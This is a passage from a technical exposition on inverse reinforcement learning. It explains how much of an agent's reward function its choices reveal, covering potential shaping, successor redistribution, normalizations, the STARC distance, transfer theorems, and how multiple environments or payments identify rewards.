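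If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a|s). Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this log-policy reward as a stand-in for the unknown one. An agent with this reward aims only to keep to its habits, since it loses little by taking usual actions and a lot by taking rare ones. It behaves identically to an agent with a goal in the ordinary sense.

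Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that fitting a log-policy reward with a standard inverse reinforcement learning method is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the agent's actions. Inferring a reward can therefore add something to plain imitation only if the observer has grounds for restricting which reward functions are allowed.

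Some methods impose a restriction of this kind without stating it. According to Cao and colleagues, methods that give each trajectory a probability based on the exponential of its total reward in effect treat the value function as constant, and so assume that the agent cares only about immediate rewards.

### More states, more actions

A softmax agent's choices leave n dimensions free in a reward on states and actions, one for the value v(s) of each of the n states. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 dimensions, and 10 of them are free.

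Adding an action to every state brings n new rewards and n new probabilities, so the number of free dimensions doesn't change. A fifth action in the 10-state environment raises the number of rewards to 50, but 10 dimensions stay free. Adding a state brings k new rewards but only k − 1 independent probabilities, so one more dimension becomes free.

Adding states reduced the average share of goals that remained possible for an optimal agent, but for a softmax agent, going from 10 states to 20 doubles the number of free dimensions. Each added state gives the observer more evidence in total, but it also adds one unknown that no amount of this kind of evidence can resolve.

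One of the n free dimensions affects no decision in any environment, because raising every v(s) by the same amount c raises every reward by (1 − γ)c. The other n − 1 shift reward between the present and the future.

The count also assumes that the observer knows λ. Doubling both λ and all the rewards leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so the observer cannot distinguish an agent with strong preferences and a lot of noise from one with weak preferences and little noise. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 and measure rewards in those units. If λ is unknown, there are n + 1 free dimensions, unless the agent takes all actions equally often.

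### Rewards on transitions

When the reward can also depend on the next state, the remaining ambiguity has two sources. One is potential shaping, which adds a reward based on the change in a "potential" Φ between states:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions cancel out except for the first term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

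The total depends only on where the agent starts, so the agent's actions cannot change it. The v in Theorem 1 works the same way, with the opposite sign.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. They introduced potential shaping and proved that it always preserves the best policy. They also proved that any change to the reward other than potential shaping and positive scaling may lead to worse policies, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

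An observer who knows the transition probabilities still faces a second source of ambiguity. Successor redistribution moves reward among an action's possible next states while keeping its expected value the same. Suppose a step on a slippery floor ends at X 80% of the time and at Y 20% of the time. An agent that gets 1 in either case has the same expected reward as one that gets nothing at X and 5 at Y. Both find the step equally attractive, even though the first doesn't care where it lands and the second cares only about reaching Y. Redistribution also allows any reward on transitions that never happen, such as a jump from A to C in the corridor.

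Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and successor redistribution account for all the ambiguity. Their Theorem 45 covers a softmax agent that plans as if it will act perfectly later. Two reward functions give this agent the same policy if and only if they differ by these two transformations. Theorem 46 gives the same result for an agent that allows for its own future randomness.

In both cases, the action probabilities determine the differences in Q between the actions in each state, so two reward functions with the same policy must have Q values that differ by an amount c(s) that depends only on the state. Their expected rewards then differ by c(s) − γE[c(s′)], which is potential shaping. Any remaining difference doesn't affect expected rewards, so it must be redistribution.

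A reward on transitions has n²k numbers. For each state and action, redistribution leaves n − 1 of the n rewards free, because only their expected value matters. That makes nk(n − 1), or n²k − nk, free dimensions. Potential shaping adds another n, and the two never overlap, since the only potential that changes no expected reward is zero. The total is

$$n^2k - n(k-1)$$

With four actions, the counts are as follows. The rows for rewards on states only assume a condition explained below.

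| States | Reward depends on | Numbers in the reward | Free dimensions | Percentage free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | State | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | State and action | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 10 | State, action and next state | 400 | 370 | 92.5% |
| 100 | State | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | State and action | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| 100 | State, action and next state | 40,000 | 39,700 | 99.25% |

When rewards depend on transitions, extra actions do add free dimensions. A fifth action in the 10-state environment raises the number from 370 to 460, because each action has ten possible next states and the agent's choices show only how good the action is on average across them.

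Of the 370 free dimensions, 360 come from redistribution. They exist because of how the observer chose to describe the goal, and they disappear if the observer replaces the transition rewards with their expected values.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the observer can assume that the reward depends only on the state, one environment is often enough to recover it up to a constant. In the corridor, staying in B and moving right from B earn the same immediate reward, so the difference of 0.90 between their log probabilities must come from where they lead. Dividing by the discount factor of 0.9 shows that C is worth 1 more than B. The log probabilities of staying and moving left differ by 0.81, so B is worth 0.9 more than A.

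A state's reward is its value minus the discounted value of the best next state. If x is the unknown value of C, the rewards in A, B and C are 0.1x − 1, 0.1x − 1 and 0.1x. The observer now knows that A and B have equal rewards and that C's reward is exactly 1 higher. When the agent was optimal, the observer could tell from its walk to C only that the reward in B was between −9 and 1.

Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which an observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant. It concerns functions on the states whose expected value at the next step does not depend on the action, whatever the current state. All such functions must be constant, because a non-constant one could be added to the agent's value function without changing its choices.

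When the outcome of every action is certain, the observer can check the condition by linking any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if these links connect all the states. In the corridor, the agent can reach A, B or C in one step from B, so all three are linked.

The test fails for an agent that alternates between daytime tasks and evening activities, where any task is available each morning and any activity is available after any task. Its choices let the observer compare tasks with tasks and activities with activities, but not tasks with activities. Adding 1 to the reward for every task and subtracting 1/γ from the reward for every activity would not change the agent's choices, because an evening always follows a day. Its choices therefore leave two dimensions of the reward free instead of one.

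Such regular structure is the main obstacle to meeting the condition. If the transition probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the condition would hold with probability one even with only two actions.

But an observer who assumes state-only rewards risks being wrong. With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy has 30 independent probabilities, while a state-only reward has only nine numbers that can affect the policy. No state-only reward can therefore explain most policies, so the data can show that the assumption is false. If that happens, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v with the best least-squares fit, which in some sense makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action.

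Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, relies on this assumption. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from an imitator's, then splits the classifier's score into a state reward and a potential. Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that even perfect training recovers only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. The split identifies the expert's reward only if that reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the data cover a sufficiently connected environment, and training reaches its exact optimum.

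### Why the ambiguity is harmless in a fixed environment

A softmax agent's choices leave many dimensions of its reward function free, but all the reward functions in the consistent set rank policies in the same order. For rewards on states and actions, Van der Laan and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that switching from one reward function in the set to another changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the differences in value between policies stay the same.

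The two reward functions in the earlier table provide a check. With v = (0, 0), always staying is worth −2.2 starting from state 2, and always switching is worth −9.5. With v = (0, 10), they are worth 7.8 and 0.5. Both values rise by 10, so staying is still better by 7.3.

Successor redistribution doesn't affect this result, because it leaves every policy's value unchanged. Skalse and Abate also prove the converse, that two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if they differ by potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. The choices of a softmax agent with a known λ thus reveal its entire ranking of policies and the scale of its preferences.

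The number of free dimensions is therefore a poor guide to how much an observer still needs to know. Someone choosing between policies for a softmax agent in the same environment can use any reward function that fits the agent's choices, even if 39,700 of the 40,000 dimensions are free. An optimal agent with three actions in a single state leaves only three dimensions free, but the observer cannot tell which of the two rejected actions the agent prefers.

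The observer can also predict how the agent would respond to losing some of its options. Van der Laan and colleagues consider a platform that removes an item from its menu, or a clinic that restricts its list of treatments. The softmax agent's new policy is the same under every reward function in the set, so the observer can calculate it from the log-policy reward alone. This works because the agent's remaining options still lead to the same states with the same probabilities. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, the prediction may be wrong, because the free dimensions can then greatly affect the new policy.

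### What normalizations achieve

Economists had found the same ambiguity almost two decades before Cao and colleagues' theorem. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) studied what can be learned about people's payoffs from their choices over time, without assuming a particular formula for those payoffs. They built on Hotz and Miller's 1993 method for recovering differences in value from choice probabilities. As Kang explains, Magnac and Thesmar proved that two payoff functions with the same choice probabilities, transition probabilities and discount factor differ only by what machine learning researchers call potential shaping.

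The economists' usual remedy is a normalization, an extra condition that selects one reward function from the set. The most common one gives a known reward, usually zero, to one action in each state, called the anchor action. For a shopper, the anchor might be buying nothing. Setting f(s, a) to zero for the anchor action in the formula from Theorem 1 gives

$$V(s) = -\lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a_s]$$

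where a_s is the anchor action in state s. This is one equation for each of the n unknown values. It has the same form as the equation for the value of always taking the anchor action, with −λ log π(a_s|s) as the reward, so it has exactly one solution. Once the observer knows V, the formula gives every other reward.

Van der Laan and colleagues generalize this by fixing the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy. If that policy always takes the anchor action, this is the usual normalization. If it takes all actions equally often and the average is fixed at zero, the rewards in each state must sum to zero.

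In the two-state example, where the agent goes to or remains in state 2 with a probability of 80%, different conditions give these rewards:

| Condition | State 1, stay | State 1, switch | State 2, stay | State 2, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 |
| Switching earns 0 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Rewards sum to 0 in each state | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
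| Reward depends only on state, with 0 in state 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

A large one-time gain from moving to state 2 or a modest benefit from each step spent there can explain the same behavior. Under all four conditions, an agent that starts in state 2 does 7.3 better by always staying than by always switching.

Kang describes the anchor condition as "a *normalization*, not a restriction" because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is right for behavior in one environment, where every policy that gives each action a positive probability has exactly one reward function in which staying earns zero, and exactly one in which switching does. For the same reason, no behavior in that environment could show that the agent's real reward for staying is not zero. Behavior can count against the state-only condition, however. For example, no state-only reward would fit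 an agent that stayed in state 2 with a probability of 90% but left state 1 with a probability of 80%.

A normalized reward is therefore the agent's true reward only if the condition used to normalize it is true of the agent. Assigning zero reward to buying nothing may be reasonable for a shopper who loses nothing by waiting, but is less reasonable for someone who has run out of medicine. An observer can use any convenient normalization if the aim is only to compare policies in the same environment, but needs evidence that the condition holds to learn what the agent values.

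Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that such evidence could come from a separate dataset that records actual rewards for actions drawn from the reference policy. The observer can then estimate the average reward in each state instead of assuming it. With 10 states, the observer estimates 10 averages, one for each dimension that the agent's choices leave free.

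## Why a goal that fits old behavior can mispredict behavior with new options

Researchers expected a reward function to carry over to new situations better than a policy would. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual reason, which it credits to Russell. A slight change in the environment, such as noisier movement, can make a learned policy useless without changing the agent's goal, so an observer who knows the goal can work out the new best policy. If the new environment has extra states, the observer only needs to extend the reward function to them.

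The argument is sound for the agent's true reward function. But an observer has only some reward function that fits the old behavior, and the dimensions that this behavior doesn't determine can matter in a new environment. How much they matter depends on how far apart two goals that fit the old behavior can be in the new environment, and on what share of all such goals leads to a wrong prediction.

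### A gamble with two results

Suppose an agent can either refuse a gamble and get 0 for certain, or accept it and end up at X or Y with equal probability. Under an "even" goal, X and Y are worth 1 each. Under an "uneven" goal, X is worth 1 + c and Y is worth 1 − c, for some number c. The gamble is worth 1 under both goals, so under either one an optimal agent accepts it and a softmax agent with β = 1 accepts it 73% of the time. The goals differ only by successor redistribution, so no number of observed choices can distinguish them.

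Now let the probability of X change to p. The even goal still values the gamble at 1, but the uneven goal values it at

$$p(1+c) + (1-p)(1-c) = 1 + (2p-1)c$$

At p = 0.9 the gamble is worth 1 + 0.8c. If c = −10, X is worth −9 and Y is worth 11, so the gamble is worth −7. An optimal agent with this goal refuses it, and a softmax agent accepts it less than once in a thousand times. An observer who had settled on the even goal would still predict 73%. If the goal is more extreme, a much smaller change in p can make the gamble's value negative. At p = 0.51 the gamble is worth 1 + 0.02c, which is negative if c is below −50.

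Recording only the gamble's expected reward of 1 would not have helped the observer, because that simplification is valid for only one set of transition probabilities, as Skalse and Abate point out.

### Measuring the distance between two goals

Comparing two reward functions number by number can be misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot and the agent's preferences not at all, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are nearly equal but express opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate therefore use a family of distances called STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison". Each is relative to a particular environment. The one they use as their standard works as follows:

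1. Among all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and successor redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, which is the square root of that sum, so that scale no longer matters. If the length is zero, leave it alone.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

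Suppose Ana and Ben each choose one of three fruits. There is only one state, so potential shaping can only add a constant, and the first step amounts to subtracting the average rating.

| | Ana: apple, pear, plum | Ben: apple, pear, plum |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| After step 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0.71, −0.71, 0 |

The straight-line distance between the last two rows of numbers is 1, so the STARC distance is 0.5. The STARC distance is 0 exactly when two goals rank all policies the same way. Its maximum is 1, which it reaches when the two rankings are opposite, as with ratings of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2).

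The STARC distance limits regret, which is what someone loses by the true goal's standard when they switch to a policy that the learned goal ranks at least as high as their current one. Skalse and Abate prove that the worst-case regret, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. The constants depend on the environment. The worst-case regret is therefore small if and only if the distance is small, and any other distance with both bounds differs from STARC by at most constant factors.

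For example, Ben is indifferent between a guaranteed plum and an even chance of an apple or a pear. If someone used Ben's ratings to choose for Ana, they might give her the plum, and she would lose 1.5 out of a range of 2. But if they always picked Ben's favorite, Ana would lose nothing, because both like apples best. So a learned goal can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true goal and still give perfect results if only its best policy is used. Near a distance of 1 this is impossible, because the learned goal's best policy is close to the worst policy under the true goal.

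After the first step, only the difference between accepting and refusing the gamble remains. The distance between the even goal and the uneven goal with c = −10 is therefore 0 when X and Y are equally likely, and 1 when X has a probability of 0.9.

### The transfer theorems

Skalse and Abate's Theorems 52 and 53 cover changes in transition probabilities. They apply to any behavioral model in which redistribution leaves behavior unchanged, including the optimal agent and both kinds of softmax agent. They require only that one action in one state lead to its next states with different probabilities than before, however small the difference. Theorem 52 shows that some goals that produce the same old behavior have different optimal policies in the new environment. Theorem 53 shows that, for any observed behavior, the consistent set contains pairs of goals whose distance in the new environment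 is as close to 1 as one likes.

The proof starts with a single action whose probabilities have changed. From the old behavior, an observer can learn at most the action's expected reward under the old probabilities, but wants to know its expected reward under the new ones. Two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other, because each sums to one. Rewards can therefore be chosen to keep the old expected value and produce any new one. With 10 states and 4 actions, redistribution leaves 360 dimensions free. If the probabilities change for all 40 pairs of state and action, 320 of those dimensions still have no effect on expected rewards. The other 40 now affect them, which is just enough to give the 40 new expected rewards any values.

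We can get a distance close to 1 by using a reward function whose average value is zero in the old environment but which affects decisions in the new one. Adding a huge multiple of it to a goal that fits the behavior gives one new goal, and subtracting the same multiple gives another. Both still fit the behavior, but they are nearly opposite in the new environment because the huge multiple far outweighs the original goal they share. In the gamble, this corresponds to comparing a very large positive c with a very large negative one.

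Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land one square to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right. Moves in other directions slip in the same way. One agent gets a reward of 1 for any step to the right, straight or diagonal. Another gets −1 for a step straight right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right. Both get the opposite amounts for steps to the left and nothing for steps straight up or down. On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns both agents an average of 1, so they behave identically. If the floor dries and moves no longer slip, the first agent still heads right, but the second heads left.

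Theorems 54 and 55 are the counterparts for a change in the discount factor, γ. They rely on potential shaping instead of redistribution, and require only that in at least one state, the agent's actions affect where it goes next. Suppose an agent can travel to its destination directly or through a stop, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the stop. With γ = 0.9, it would make the same choice if it instead got 91 for reaching the stop and lost 100 on leaving it one step later, since 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1. But with γ = 0.95, this second reward would make the detour worth 91 − 95 = −4, and the agent would skip it.

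### How likely the worst case is

The theorems show that some goals in the set make badly wrong predictions, but they don't show that most of them do. In the gamble, the share depends on which values of c the observer thinks possible. If all values in a range are equally likely, these are the shares of goals that reverse the agent's choice:

| Probability of X | Reversal needs c below | Share reversed, c from −10 to 10 | Share reversed, c from −100 to 100 |
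|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −50 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.6 | −5 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 0.75 | −2 | 40% | 49% |
| 0.9 | −1.25 | 44% | 49.4% |

If c is between −10 and 10, a shift of one percentage point does not cause a reversal. Theorem 53 puts no limit on c, so even the smallest change is enough to cause one.

Capping the size of every reward doesn't necessarily fix this. An optimal agent with rewards of −9 and 11 makes the same choices if all its rewards are divided by 11, which brings them within a cap of 1. The observer needs to limit c, the hidden part of the goal, relative to the average of 1, the part that the choices reveal. A cap does help with a softmax agent whose β is known, because its choices reveal that average exactly. If no reward can be larger than 20 in either direction, c is between −19 and 19, and a shift to 0.51 cannot reverse which option the agent prefers.

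Skalse and Abate also consider other assumptions. Assuming only that the true goal is plausible helps little, because for every goal, plausible or not, a very different goal fits the same behavior. A learning method that favors certain goals also helps little on its own, because whichever goal it selects, another goal that fits the behavior is at least about half the maximum distance away. Assumptions can help when they restrict both the true goal and the goals that the method may select. If the true goal has a 95% chance of belonging to some class, and the method selects only from that class, then a guarantee that holds within the class holds with 95% probability.

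One such restriction is to let rewards depend on the state and action but not on the next state. This rules out redistribution, so Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply, but potential shaping can still produce reward functions that fit the same behavior and make different predictions. For example, the softmax agent from the previous section chooses state 2 as its next state 80% of the time. Under one reward function that fits, it gets −0.22 for staying in state 2 and −1.61 for switching out of it. Under another, it gets 0.78 for staying and 8.39 for switching. If the switch jams, so that both actions leave the agent in state 2, only these immediate rewards matter. The first reward function still predicts that the agent will choose to stay 80% of the time. The second predicts that it will try the switch 99.95% of the time, because the 8.39 previously offset the loss from leaving a valuable state,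 and the agent now gets it without leaving.

Rewards that depend only on the state are safer for predicting behavior with new options. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a learned reward function "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true one under every set of transition probabilities being considered. If the agent's true reward depends only on the state and the observer recovers it up to a constant, the learned reward meets this standard.

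### Guarantees for small changes

More modest guarantees are possible if the observer accepts some error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study softmax and similar agents with bounded rewards on states and actions. They prove that a reward function learned from one agent works almost as well as the true one if the new transition probabilities are close enough to the old. With perfect data, the loss is at most a constant times D² sin² θ. Here D is the largest distance between two allowed reward functions, and θ is the largest angle between the sets of potential-shaping rewards in the two environments. The angle is small when the probabilities have changed little:

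$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}\;\lVert P-P'\rVert$$

The last factor measures how much the transition probabilities changed. Halving the change cuts the guaranteed loss to about a quarter, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the agent becomes more patient. With 10 states and 4 actions, the multiplier on the change is 14 for γ = 0.9 and 157 for γ = 0.99.

This is compatible with the transfer theorems because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of rewards and measure loss in units of reward, whereas STARC ignores scale. They also note that an observer cannot use one agent's behavior to guarantee zero loss in every nearby environment without narrowing the class of reward functions.

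*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of bound to any new transition probabilities. It splits the loss into one part that shrinks with more demonstrations and another that doesn't. The second part grows with the square of the largest allowed reward size. It also depends on how strongly behavior in the new environment responds to aspects of the reward that the old environments could not reveal.

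Their experiments suggest that the fixed part can be large. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, took 100 demonstrations from one environment, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new ones. The worst loss was 0.18 for the inferred reward function and 0.15 for a copy of the agent's policy. With a more uneven mix of environments, the losses were 0.24 and 0.20. So the inferred reward function transferred less well than the policy in the worst case, although researchers had expected reward functions to transfer better. The comparison doesn't show which does better in a typical new environment.

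### New actions

All these results assume that the agent has the same states and actions before and after the change, so they don't cover newly available actions. If rewards depend on the state and action, adding one action to each of n states adds n unknown rewards that did not affect the agent's earlier choices. These rewards remain undetermined even if the observer knows every other reward exactly. The new action could be slightly better or slightly worse than the agent's old favorite, and both possibilities fit everything the observer has seen. A prediction can therefore be wrong even without an extreme goal like the one with c below −50.

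Suppose an observer has learned the exact differences between a softmax diner's ratings of ten dishes from her choices. The observer can predict her orders if the restaurant drops a dish, but not if it adds an eleventh. If we assume that all eleven ratings are independent draws from the same distribution, the new dish has a 1 in 11 chance of being her favorite, but that figure comes entirely from the assumption.

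The observer can predict better if the new action leads somewhere familiar and the agent cares only about where it ends up. In the three-square corridor, with a reward of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, walking from A is worth 8.1. A new action that jumps straight from A to C would be worth 9, so the agent should jump. But if the agent dislikes jumping by more than 0.9, it will keep walking, and its past walks contain no evidence about whether it dislikes jumping. If the jump leads to a new square, D, the observer doesn't know D's value either, so extending the reward function to new states, as the survey recommends, requires guessing.

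Some new options look like changed probabilities. For example, an agent may always have been able to push a certain door, but the door was locked and now opens, so the chance of reaching the room behind it has gone from 0 to 1. In the gamble, a terrible X had to come with an excellent Y, or the agent would not have accepted. The value of a room the agent could never reach has no such constraint, so any value fits the old behavior. A limit on how good or bad the room could be would keep the error small if the door opened only one time in a hundred, but when it opens every time, the error can be as large as the limit allows.

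Old behavior contains evidence about a new option if the agent could have worked toward that option before it became available. If an agent had spent hours trying to pick the lock on a door, an observer would have good reason to expect the agent to go through once the door opened.

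## How more environments and more data narrow the set

An observer can watch an agent in a second environment and keep only the reward functions that fit its behavior in both. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity, only one of which this can remove. Representational ambiguity consists of differences in scale and constant shifts. These affect no decision in any environment, so the observer cannot remove this ambiguity and does not need to. Experimental ambiguity, the removable kind, consists of differences that would affect the agent's decisions in some environment, but not in those tried so far.

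The flat reward is also consistent with the behavior observed in every experiment. An indifferent agent can behave exactly like an agent with real preferences, so a method that always classified the first as indifferent would misclassify the second. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to recover the reward function, up to scale and shift, only if it isn't flat.

In one maze, an agent walks to square x but may also value square y, and moving the walls shows whether it does. In one new layout, the agent goes to y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no reward in the other squares, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what x is worth. Moving a wall is an intervention, and interventions can also distinguish causal graphs that passive data cannot.

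### Environments made to order

When the observer can decide where every action leads and sees an optimal agent's choice in every state, Amin and Singh's two-stage method needs few environments.

The observer first looks for the best and worst states. It pairs up the states and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. If the agent stays, its current state is worth at least as much as the other. One environment can contain all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, as in a knockout tournament. A second tournament finds the worst state.

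The observer then places every other state on a scale from 0, for the worst, to 1, for the best. In each of these states, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent gambles at α = 0.5, its current state is worth at most 0.5. The observer then tries α = 0.75 and keeps halving the range of possible values in this way for all states at once.

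These are the numbers of experiments needed to find every reward to within 0.01:

| States | Finding the best | Finding the worst | Placing the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 46 |

In general, the number of environments needed grows in proportion to log(n/ε), where n is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. It grows slowly because the observer sees the agent's choice in every state of each environment. The number of choices the observer has to see still grows in proportion to n, so larger option spaces require more evidence but not many more environments.

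### Choosing from a limited menu

Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also study an observer with a fixed menu of environments. They measure progress by the share of reward functions that each experiment rules out. At each step, their greedy method picks the environment that would rule out the most reward functions if the agent behaved in the least informative way consistent with what the observer has seen.

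Greedy choices work well here because experiments have diminishing returns. An observation rules out at least as many reward functions early on as it would later, when fewer are left. After about 46 experiments, the greedy method comes within one percentage point of the share of reward functions that the best possible plan with 10 experiments is guaranteed to rule out.

An observer who has ruled out 99% of reward functions may still know very little about any single state's reward. With 100 states, a set that covers 95.5% of the allowed range for every state's reward takes up only 1% of the volume of all reward functions.

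In a simulation, the observer could build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When the observer used only one maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward was more than 5, even with the best of 100 mazes and the best tuning. After 25 mazes, the greedy method reduced the largest error to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy method reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

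These errors also depend on how the observer chose one reward function from those that still fit. The selection rule favored rewards close to zero, which suited a grid where 94 squares had zero reward, so the errors might be larger for an agent with a more complicated reward function. All the methods with several mazes used the same rule, so the comparison between them is fair.

### Paying the agent

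An observer who cannot rebuild an environment may still be able to change the agent's rewards in it. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person whose unknown intrinsic rewards stay the same across tasks, while each task adds its own known rewards. A driver, for example, might have an intrinsic reward for courtesy to pedestrians and a task reward for parking.

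If the observer chooses the task rewards, it can find how much each state is worth to the agent. The agent can stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. If the agent stays when the observer adds a penalty of 0.5, the state is worth at least 0.5 to the agent. With intrinsic rewards between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find the worth of every state to within 0.01, however many states there are.

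Payments also remove ambiguity about the scale of an agent's rewards. An agent that values a state at 2 and one that values it at 4 may behave identically until someone offers each 3 to leave. Amin and colleagues prove that two intrinsic reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in all tasks with such payments only if they differ by a constant. Whether scale matters therefore depends on whether something of known value can enter the agent's decisions.

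The observer has less power when it cannot choose the tasks. In another version of the problem, tasks arrive in any order, even the least helpful one, and a learner proposes a policy for each. The person demonstrates the right policy only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of reward functions, that contains the true one, and acts as if the center were true. Each correction shows that the truth lies in one half of the ellipsoid, so the learner draws a smaller ellipsoid around that half. With d unknown rewards, the number of corrections can never exceed

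$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

With 10 states, one of which serves as the reference, d is 9. If ε is 0.01, the person needs to correct the learner at most 1,276 times, even over millions of tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) corrections in the worst case, so the number of corrections must grow with the number of states.

A learner can need few corrections without knowing the person's goal. If the same task keeps recurring, one demonstration is enough for the learner to perform it perfectly, and the repeats rule out no more goals. If no possible task could lead to another mistake, the learner has found the intrinsic rewards to within ε, but it cannot guarantee that it will reach that point when it doesn't choose the tasks.

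### Two environments for a softmax agent

A softmax agent with known noise λ reveals much more in each environment, so the number of free dimensions is again the useful measure. In a single environment, a reward on states and actions has n free dimensions, one for the value v(s) of each state. A second environment introduces n new unknown values ṽ(s), because the same rewards are worth something different when actions lead elsewhere. But both environments must give the same reward for every state and action. Setting the two expressions for that reward equal gives

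$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)} = \tilde v(s) - v(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde v(s')]$$

where the tildes mark the second environment. The observer knows the left side. This makes nk equations for 2n unknowns, or 40 equations for 20 unknowns with 10 states and 4 actions.

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if these equations leave only a constant undetermined. They prove in Theorem 2 that behavior in two such environments either determines the reward function up to a constant or fits no reward function. If none fits, some assumption is wrong, such as the assumption that the agent has the same goal in both environments.

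Adding states doesn't increase the number of environments needed. If an environment has n states and k actions, with k at least 2, then nk is at least 2n, so two environments can be enough for 10 states or for a million.

Changing what one action does can be enough to identify the reward. In the earlier two-state example, the agent can stay or switch, and it chooses state 2 as its next state 80% of the time. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, this behavior fits an agent that likes being in state 2, an agent that likes the act of going there, and many mixtures of the two. Suppose switching stops working in state 2, so both actions leave the agent there. If the agent now chooses to switch half the time in state 2, it doesn't care about the action itself, and the equations have one solution, with a reward of 1.54 in state 2 and 0 in state 1, up to a constant. If it still chooses to stay 80% of the time,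 both states have the same value, and the agent prefers staying to switching in state 2 and switching to staying in state 1.

To test whether two environments are value-distinguishing, the observer can put the coefficients of the unknowns into a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns. The environments are value-distinguishing if the rank of the matrix, its number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. The rank can't be 2n, because the constant always stays free. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in inverse reinforcement learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) uses a rank test of this kind for agents that share a reward function but face different transition probabilities. The test needs no data on behavior, so an observer can apply it before running an experiment.

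Agents with the same goal but different patience can also provide the second environment. If only the discount factor differs, the rank test reduces to the condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable in a single environment. The corridor meets this condition, so observing softmax agents there with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 would reveal even rewards that depend on the action. The agent that alternates between daytime tasks and evening activities does not meet it for any pair of discount factors.

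A deadline can serve the same purpose within a single environment. On its last step, an agent has no future to consider apart from any final payoff, so its choice probabilities reveal differences in immediate reward. Its earlier choices in the same state also depend on the value of what comes next. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the final payoff is known and the reward doesn't change over time, a long enough deadline can determine the reward up to a constant. Three steps are enough for an agent that starts in A in the three-square corridor.

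### Environments that differ too little

The rank test gives a yes or no, but with real data the size of the difference between environments also matters. Suppose the switch in state 2 fails only 1% of the time instead of always. The environments still pass the test, but if the agent's true rewards are 0 in state 1 and 1.54 in state 2, the failures lower its probability of staying in state 2 only from 80% to 79.8%. The observer would need nearly 50,000 choices just to make the standard error as small as this change. With a switch that always fails, the probability drops to 50%, which a few dozen choices would reveal.

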